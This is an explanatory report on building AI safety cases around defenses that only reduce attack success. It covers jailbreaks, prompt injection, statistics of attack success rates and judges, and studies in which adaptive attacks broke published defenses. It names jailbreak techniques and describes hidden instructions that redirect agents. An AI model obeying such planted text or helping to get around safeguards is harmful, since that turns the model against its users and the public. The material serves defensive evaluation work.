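# How safety cases should treat defenses that only lower attack success rates

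## Safety cases, attacks and defenses

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries have relied on safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers and government institutes have been adapting the format to "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Part of the danger from these models comes from attackers. Some are users who want help that the developer meant to withhold. Others are outsiders who plant instructions where an AI agent (a model that can act, for example by browsing or sending messages) will read them. Almost all of the defenses developers use, which they often call "safeguards", make attacks fail more often without making them impossible. Deciding how much such a partial improvement should count in a safety case is harder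 than it looks.

### The parts of a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the practice spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to question the design rules traditionally used for assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport. They objected that the rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Under a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer gives them a convincing argument that it is safe.

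Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In their sketch for a widely available AI model, the developer must show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, including who can use the model, which defenses are running and how long the case stays valid. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account has access, and the developer must write a new case once the model has improved beyond a set allowance. The evidence includes test results, expert judgments and reports from red teams, the people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The arguments explain why this evidence shows that the objectives are met.

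Researchers disagree about whether a number like one in ten million is usable yet. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose the qualitative objective "no unacceptable cyber risk" instead because, they argue, nobody can currently evaluate quantitative thresholds for frontier AI reliably.

Their template also shows how a developer can turn an untestable claim into testable ones. "No unacceptable cyber risk" is too vague to check, so the developer first splits it into parts, a step that Goemans and colleagues call decomposition. Cyber risk divides into familiar and novel kinds of attack. The familiar kinds divide again into specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical novice who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. In the next step, called substitution, the developer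 replaces claims about real-world ability with claims about performance on a test, here a set of hacking exercises. Anyone with the results can then verify the lowest-level claim, that the model scored no higher on these exercises than a cybersecurity apprentice.

Each step down in the argument adds an assumption. Decomposition is sound only if the list of scenarios is complete, and substitution only if the exercises resemble real hacking. Goemans and colleagues include these assumptions in the structure as separate claims, alongside "defeaters", the reasons or findings that would undermine a claim. When the argument concerns a defense, the lowest claim is usually a count of the attacks that succeeded in a test. The accompanying assumption is that the test attacks resemble those that will come after release, and much of the difficulty with partial defenses comes from that assumption.

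Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. They also note that some authors think safety cases give a false sense of assurance. Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers have used them. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. AI safety cases have tended to start with a finished model in which the developer could not find a problem. Such an argument can be no stronger than the developer's search for problems, which matters a great deal when other people will keep searching after release.

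### When the model could do the harm

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it cannot do the harm in question. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument and describe its usual form. A red team lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. It then designs tasks that the model would have to master to cause a catastrophe in any of these ways. The developer trains the model specifically to perform the tasks and shows that it still fails. The weak point is the list, since a red team is unlikely to think of everything. But the argument has the major advantage of not depending on any defense, because an attack that gets past the model's restrictions cannot extract an ability that the model lacks.

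An argument from defenses concedes the ability. The model could help to cause the harm, and the developer argues that the defenses will stop it from doing so. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, such an argument draws on two categories. "Control" arguments rest on measures around the model, such as monitoring, while "trustworthiness" arguments rest on the model's own consistent behavior, including its resistance to manipulation by users. A developer who both trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and screens its answers is using both. (Their fourth category, "deference", would rely on the judgment of trusted AI advisors and is meant for much more powerful systems.)

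Developers cannot choose freely between the two approaches because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, if capabilities keep growing, models will eventually cross the thresholds on which inability arguments depend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise states that once a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer needs explicit measures against their misuse. The worked example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical assistant that tests have already confirmed could meaningfully help someone do harm.

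This has already happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added defenses to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That uncertainty was enough to defeat the inability argument, even without proof that the models were dangerous.

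Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the launch announcement from June 2026, describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with defenses against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity defenses lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November successors and says the defenses made general release possible. Since the underlying abilities are the same, a safety case for offering Fable to everyone has to rest on the defenses.

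Buhl and colleagues warn that methods for supporting arguments other than inability arguments are much less established, and that developers will come to depend on these methods just as their models become able to do more damage.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a user help that its developer meant to block. For example, a developer might set up a bookshop's chatbot never to reveal the endings of detective novels. When a customer asks who the murderer is, the chatbot declines. The customer then asks for a quiz, with answers, for a reading group that has finished the book, and the chatbot names the murderer in the answers. The attacker is the user, and the people harmed are the friends the customer tells. In the cases that worry developers, the user wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and the people harmed are also outside the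 conversation. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that unlock a whole class of blocked requests, because many people can use a single discovery for many purposes.

In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, to turn the agent against its user. In another invented example, someone asks an agent to compare the cafés in a neighborhood and book a table at the best one. The owner of a mediocre café has added invisible text to its web page, instructing AI agents to rank it first. The agent follows the instruction and books a table there. This time the user has done nothing wrong but is the one harmed, and the attacker may never learn who the user was. If the agent handled email or payments, the user could lose private documents or money through the same method.

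Some defenses can help against jailbreaks but not against prompt injections. For example, a developer can ban a user who keeps trying to jailbreak a model, but banning the victim of a prompt injection wouldn't stop the attacker.

### The main kinds of defense

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline requests that break the rules, often by constructing attacks and training the model to handle them properly. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a "cat and mouse" game, since developers need specific examples of failure to train against and attackers keep producing new ones.

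Classifiers are AI systems separate from the main model. An input classifier checks a request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. In Fable 5, flagged requests go to a less capable model instead of being refused outright. Anthropic tuned these classifiers to be cautious and accepted that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. On average, they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

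Prompt-based defenses are text that the developer gives the model along with the user's request. The text may restate the rules or mark a web page as material to read, not instructions to follow. These defenses are easy to add, but they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

Account bans and identity checks act on the user. In the example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, the developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans them, and in egregious cases reports them to the authorities. Identity checks keep a banned user from simply opening another account, so each failed attempt has consequences for the attacker.

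Restrictions on what an agent can do limit the damage after an attack has succeeded. A developer can confine the agent to a "sandbox", a closed environment without access to certain files or websites, or require a person to approve important actions. These restrictions also make the agent less useful. For example, blocking an agent from posting to the internet prevents it from leaking a document there but also from publishing its user's announcement. Human approval is weakened by people's tendency to trust automated systems more than they should.

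None of these defenses stops every attack. Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts", and Anthropic considers it likely impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks. The company says it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

### Random failure and deliberate attack

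*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from FAR.AI, compares AI defenses to the engines of an airplane, which can still land safely if one of them fails. The comparison is sensible as advice to install more than one defense, but it can mislead readers about what a failure rate means. Engines fail because of wear, faulty parts or bird strikes, none of which depends on someone having studied the engine. If engineers run enough engines for enough hours under realistic conditions, the failure rate they observe is a fair estimate of the rate in service.

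The people who choose a defense's inputs want it to fail and, as Timm and colleagues note, look for the weakest link. The team built jailbreaks from a common pool of known techniques, 1,000 by random combination and 500 with expert guidance. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous domains. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (about 6%) were universal, compared with 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The models and the pool of techniques were the same, so the difference came from how the attacks were put together. Attackers could do better still, because the experts did not tailor their jailbreaks to any particular model and the team left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's responses. The team found no universal jailbreaks against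 Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with either approach, which is good evidence that these models are more robust against common attacks but, as the team says, no guarantee of security.

Anthropic's launch tests illustrate the same distinction. In one set of cybersecurity evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody was trying to evade them, so the result shows that the defense works when no one is working against it. In tests that did involve attackers, a program that invited outsiders to find flaws ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, while the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial period of testing. How well such results apply after release depends on how hard the testers tried. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues warn that conditions have changed significantly if users collectively put more effort into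 finding jailbreaks after release than the evaluators did before it.

Attackers also learn, so the failure rate of a defense may rise after release. A person who finds a working jailbreak can use it again and tell others, whereas a bird strike on one engine does not make the next one more likely. The failure rate may also fall, because developers can repair a flaw once they know of it.

Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases developed as separate fields, despite efforts to join them. A developer who writes a safety case about jailbreaks is therefore applying a format built largely around accidents to deliberate attacks.

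Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts against an unprotected model and 80 succeed. The developer adds defenses, the team repeats the same 100 attempts, and 2 succeed. If these were random failures, the developer could report a fortyfold improvement and expect roughly the same after deployment. But the failures come from attackers, who may all be using the two remaining methods a week later. Still, blocking the other 78 attacks surely has some value, since many would-be attackers might have tried nothing else and given up. What may the developer claim in a safety case on the basis of this result?

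## What an attack success rate measures

If two of 100 attempts succeed, the attack success rate (ASR) is 2%. ASR is the percentage researchers use most often to describe how well a defense works. It depends on what the testers counted, how many tries they allowed, which attacks they ran and how they decided that an attack had succeeded.

### Attempts, requests and scenarios

Testers can count attempts, as in the example, and report the share that succeeded. Many published rates count requests instead. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common definition. The testers choose n requests that the model ought to refuse and allow up to K attempts at each. A judge, which may be a person or a program, marks every answer as a success or a failure. Then

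ASR = (number of requests with at least one success in K attempts) ÷ n

A request that succeeds on the fiftieth attempt counts the same as one that succeeds on the first. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore consider the name "attack success rate" misleading. It suggests the share of attacks that work, but the number is the share of goals that the attacker reached. In tests of prompt injection, the unit counted may also be a scenario, which combines an agent, a user's task and a planted instruction.

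Whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by request can change which defense looks better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests against Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, under several defenses. SAGE, a defense that has the model assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of the 10,000 attempts, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. But SAGE failed on more requests: the roughly 20 attempts that got past it were spread over 12 requests, while the roughly 440 that got past the classifier were all on 10.

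The rate a safety case should use depends on the harm. If one good answer can do the damage, as with instructions for a weapon, the relevant rate is the rate per request. If the damage grows with every answer, as with fraudulent emails, the rate per attempt also matters.

### Repeated tries

Suppose that each try at a request succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened on earlier tries. One try fails with probability 1 − p. Because the tries are independent, their probabilities multiply, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

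1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for a single try, 63% for 100 tries and 98% for 392. The figure of 392 tries comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. One method scored 89% against a version of Llama 2, an open model, and the other scored 31%. But the first method sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while the second sampled only one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

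A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, because repeating a request can work even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to another version of Llama 2. None succeeded on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times at a common default setting that lets answers vary between tries, an AI judge found at least one success for half of the requests. A rough check by hand put the share at 42%.

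The formula assumes that attempts are independent. It overstates what an attacker gains by retrying if the attempts are nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in an early version of their experiment, where the 100 attempts at each request amounted to one attempt repeated because the wording never changed and the model's settings left almost no randomness in its responses. They had to rerun the whole experiment. The formula understates the gain when attackers learn from each failure and change their approach.

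The success rate also varies between requests, so it is a mistake to put an average rate into the formula. For example, two systems could both have an average success rate of 1% per try. In the first, every request has p = 1%. In the second, one request in ten has p = 10% and the rest have p = 0. After 100 tries at every request, about 63% of requests will have succeeded at least once in the first system. In the second, the share will be about 10%, and more tries can't raise it above that because the other requests never succeed.

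A developer who tries 1,000 different requests once each will see about ten successes in either system and cannot tell the two apart. Trying the same requests again would reveal the difference. The patchy system can be less safe if the vulnerable tenth includes the most dangerous requests, because an attacker who wants one of those needs only about ten tries on average, compared with about 100 in the evenly weak system.

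### How the unbroken share falls

Real models usually lie between these extremes, with some easy requests, many hard ones and a few that almost never succeed. The Beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1, is a convenient way to describe this spread. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape. Its density at p is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α + β).

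To find the share of requests that still hold after k tries, one averages (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the second exponent from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the average is a ratio of two standard integrals:

unbroken share = B(α, β + k) ÷ B(α, β) ≈ C · k^(−α) when k is large

Here B is the Beta function, which scales the density to integrate to one, and C is a constant that depends on α and β but not on k. The unbroken share falls as a power of the number of tries. If α is 0.5, for example, an attacker eventually needs 100 times as many tries to cut the unbroken share to a tenth of its value. The table adds a system of this kind, with α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, to the two above, and all three have the same success rate on a single try.

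| Tries per request | Requests fallen: every request at 1% | Requests fallen: one in ten at 10%, the rest at 0 | Requests fallen: Beta distribution with average 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 78% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how the chance that every try fails, averaged across requests, can follow a power law in the number of tries, even though for any single request it shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Easy requests tend to succeed early, so the average increasingly depends on the hard ones and shrinks more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law exactly when the distribution of success probabilities across requests follows one near zero.

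They checked this on data from "best-of-N" jailbreaking, a simple attack that randomly changes a request, for example by altering its capitalization, and resubmits it until one version works. The data covered 159 harmful requests to models from 2024, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. Failure rates for individual requests fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts, while the averages across requests followed power laws for most models. The average for Llama 3 8B fell faster because every request had succeeded within the allowed number of tries, so there were no highly resistant requests to slow the decline.

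If the curve has a known shape, a developer may be able to predict the effect of many tries from a few. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) try each request n times and find the α and β that best fit the counts of successes. To estimate the share of requests still unbroken after N tries, they multiply the share unbroken after n tries by (n/N)^α.

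The method was tested on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using 100 tries per request to predict the result of 1,000. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A naive method, which takes the observed success rate of each request as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. In one of the harder cases, random changes to the text eventually succeeded on 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini. The naive forecast was 77.2% and the new one 89.4%.

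The same experiments show why an attack's success rate at one budget is a poor guide to its rate at another. On a single try against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often than a model trained to write jailbreaks. By 15 tries the random changes had the higher success rate, and at 1,000 tries their rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. A developer who ranked the two attacks by their single-try rates would have prioritized the less effective one against attackers who can make many tries.

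In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the curve is a power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's success probability roughly follows a bell curve. This leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent rises with the number of tries instead of staying fixed. Biroli made 10,000 tries at each of 400 requests and found that the exponent rose from about 0.1 to above 2 after several hundred tries, with no sign of leveling off. Biroli also fitted the model to a separate experiment, with 100 altered versions of each request and 300 answers to each version, and used it to forecast the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 tries. On two versions of the open model Qwen, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the Beta method.

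Biroli also offers an explanation for reports that the power law gives way to exponential decline at large budgets. Once every request in the test set except the hardest has been broken, the average follows that one request, and the decline for any single request is exponential. On this account, the sudden decline results from the test set's limited size, and a larger set would postpone it.

The evidence for Biroli's curve comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models for which developers write safety cases. Most of the experiments also added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which a user of a commercial chatbot can't do, although a check with ordinary text changes gave similar results. Still, the forecasts by Feng and colleagues fit the same pattern. They were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in only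 two, as one would expect if attacks succeed on requests faster than a fixed power law allows. The largest error, about six points, was also an underestimate. Underestimates are the worse error for a safety case, because they lead the developer to expect the defense to hold on more requests than it does.

Both methods describe attackers who repeatedly try the same kind of attack. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted numbers are specific to a particular set of requests, attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these changes. Biroli excludes attacks that improve from one try to the next.

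### The judge

All these curves rely on the judge's verdicts being correct. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods against three open models and scored the results in three ways. One method translates requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A keyword judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%) for this method. An AI judge with written criteria for how specific and convincing an answer must be counted 4 (2.7%). Translation was the most successful of the eight methods under the keyword judge and the least successful under the AI judge. The team read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

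The effect of a judge's mistakes is easy to write down. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Then, on average,

measured rate = t · a + f · (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. Both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. On one system, it recognizes 90% of real successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the other, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

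For a strong defense, false successes are the larger problem, because nearly all attempts fail and the judge can miscount any of them as a success. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of real successes and miscounts 1% of failures. If a new defense cuts the true rate fivefold, from 0.5% to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only from about 1.4% to 1.1%. Counting by request increases the error, because one false success is enough to mark a request as broken. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with the same 1% error would report about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 tries each, even if every attempt had failed.

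Biroli's experiments show how large such errors can be. One automated judge flagged 4.4% of answers as harmful, and another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. When people checked a sample without knowing the verdicts, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. They found harm in 3% of the answers that both judges had passed, with a margin of error from 1% to 9%. Since the judges passed most answers, they may well have missed more harmful ones than they caught. A developer can perhaps accept false alarms, which make a defense look worse than it is. Successful attacks that the judge misses make the defense look better than it is, so a safety case that relies on an automated judge needs a check on the answers the judge passed.

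Some AI judges also give different verdicts on the same jailbreak. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked AI judges for ten verdicts on each jailbreak and counted it as a success only if all ten agreed that it was. This lowered the measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. At the highest temperature tested, the ten-verdict rule lowered one attack's measured success rate from 86% to 32%. Some of the comparisons rest on only ten requests, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

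Their stricter rule is useful for finding out whether a judge is consistent. But in a safety case, it would be strange for testers to extend the rule to the model's answers and count a jailbreak only if it works every time, because someone who wants dangerous instructions needs them only once.

### Comparing rates from different tests

Rates from different papers usually differ in several of these respects at once. Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions for a meaningful comparison. First, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, so a rate for one try shouldn't be compared with a rate for 392 tries. Second, each rate must estimate its quantity accurately, which requires suitable requests and a judge that errs equally for both rates. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code,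 so readers may be unable to check even the first condition.

The requests need to be checked as carefully as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, each meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. One was a question about how to use dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests in the category of political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. The paper behind the set had reported success rates above 80% in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy. Answering a harmless question is not a failure, so a high success rate on such a set reveals little about safety.

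The success rate depends just as much on the attack. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the rate against the open model Vicuna, as scored by a single judge, ranged from 6% for translation to 100% for a method based on persuasion. A paper could report either figure as Vicuna's attack success rate. Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on how the testers run them. At first, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that wraps it in a fictional story. The team then allowed both at most five answers per request, which gave the story method more chances and the rewriting method fewer. The rewriting method's rate fell to 16%, and the story method's rose to 66%. The rewriting method also lost four of its five starting points, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole reversal.

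A developer who compares the same model with and without a defense avoids many of these difficulties, because the requests, the attacks and the number of tries can stay the same. The judge's error rate is harder to hold constant, because a defense changes how the model responds, and the judge may misread the new responses more often than the old ones. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two automated judges often mistook a kind of safe answer peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but seldom made this mistake with other models. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at a range of attack budgets, along with the definition of success and the resources each attack used. Readers could then distinguish a model that rarely fails on one try from one that also rarely fails over many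 tries.

### What zero successes prove

When a red team finds no successful attacks, the most a developer can claim is an upper bound on the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher rate would make zero successes even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3/n. With no successes in 300 tries, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

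A rate of 1% per try is not reassuring. If all 300 tries used the same request, an attacker who makes 100 tries at that request could have a 63% chance of success. If they covered 300 different requests once each, the bound applies only to the average, and the defense could be far weaker on a few of them. If the judge detects only 80% of real successes, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

Lower rates quickly become impractical to demonstrate by testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the classic argument in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. One of their examples was flight-control software, which was required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody can establish such a rate by running the software and waiting. They also showed that, for someone who starts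 with no opinion about the failure rate, a long period without failure gives only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. Likewise, to show by testing alone that fewer than one attack in ten million succeeds, a red team would need about 30 million attempts without a success. Confidence in a much lower rate has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

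Even these modest bounds hold only for attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. If hours of effort were like random tries, the 1,000 hours that outsiders in Anthropic's program spent on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak would give a 95% bound of about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. But that bound did not apply to the testers at the UK AI Security Institute, who soon made progress toward a universal jailbreak, because they were not a random sample of the people in Anthropic's program.

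## How adaptive attackers broke published defenses

Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the kinds of attack that a red team tried. Since 2018, several research teams have retested published defenses that had low attack success rates, using attacks adapted to each defense, and few of the rates stayed low.

### What makes an attacker adaptive

A static attack is fixed in advance. For prompt injection, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines a static attacker as one who writes the planted instructions beforehand and never queries the target. An adaptive attacker queries the target, studies the responses and changes the attack until it works.

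The danger such an attacker poses depends partly on what they know. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know exactly how a defense works and lack only secrets such as passwords. This principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. In prompt injection, knowledge of the victim matters too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who knows the user's exact task from one who must write an injection that works for many possible tasks.

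Attackers also differ in the feedback they get. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues describe three levels of access in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). With "white-box" access, the attacker has the model itself and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. With intermediate access, the attacker sees how likely the model was to produce each possible word. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished answer, as an ordinary user does.

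Finally, the attack budget limits how long an attacker can keep trying. Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of computing power to learn whether anyone could break a defense, not how hard it would be. Their results are therefore better evidence that a defense can fail than of how often it will fail in use.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. To find one, an attacker usually calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and uses it to adjust the pixels in many small steps that increase the error.

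Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. The defenses' designers argued, without mathematical proof, that they would withstand attackers with full access. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless. Some, for example, added a processing step that has no gradient, while others introduced randomness. Pictures that the model would misclassify still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues changed the attack to use a smooth approximation of the step without a gradient and to average over the randomness. They then broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

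The most robust of the other defenses was adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating attacks against the classifier while it learns. One classifier trained this way still labeled 47% of the pictures correctly under the new attacks, and the results did not contradict its developers' claims.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. The team selected 13 recent defenses, almost all of which had been tested this way, and got around every one. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques. But no single strategy would have worked against all 13,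 and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks because each defense needs its own analysis.

A safety case therefore needs to describe how the red team adjusted its attacks to the defense, not just state that the attacks were adaptive. It also needs to give reviewers some reason to think the team was good at making those adjustments.

### Twelve defenses for language models

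Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations argued in October 2025 that tests of language-model defenses had fallen behind the standards for image classifiers. They selected 12 defenses from four families.

Three of the defenses add text to the prompt. Spotlighting sets trusted text apart with special markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that its developers optimized against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that screen for attacks.

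The last two defenses rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming material. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the material probably contains instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action, the instruction for that action probably came from the material it read.

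Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, all built on the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. They used the gradient attack, which resembled those on image classifiers, only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, they trained a model to attack the defense by updating it according to its scores. In the search attack, one language model rewrote the most promising attempts while another rated the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. People devised the fourth kind of attack. The team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work against each defense and checked the automated attacks' successes by hand.

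The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, on 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every test case against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it redirected the model to a different task about as effectively as with no defense. The search attack raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from a reported 2% on fixed attacks to 96%. For Spotlighting, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% figure came from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against injections.

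The fairest comparison holds the underlying model constant, so the table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated tasks such as email and travel bookings. Each attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

| Defense added | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
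|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard held up best, and successful attacks on it took more queries. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks a large share of all inputs will block some attacks too, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if its developers reduced false alarms to an acceptable level.

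The defenses did more for GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack failed against this model in every scenario even without an added defense, while the search attack succeeded in 75%. Spotlighting lowered that figure to 47% and PIGuard to 49%. The team suspects that a larger budget would have raised these rates. Still, "broken" covers a range of results, from defenses that made almost no difference to defenses that saved a third of the scenarios within the budget. The team itself recommends detectors as a useful but limited component, because they stop unsophisticated attacks. (It left out agents designed so that planted text cannot influence which actions they choose, since its attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios.)

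### People against automated search

More than 500 people competed in the human part of the study, a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them which defenses, if any, were in place. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because it counts a success by anyone who tried, while the search had only one run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. So in 2025, automated search was roughly as good as a single strong contestant and clearly worse than a crowd. The crowd is the more relevant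 standard for a widely available model, because one person who finds a working attack can share it with everyone else.

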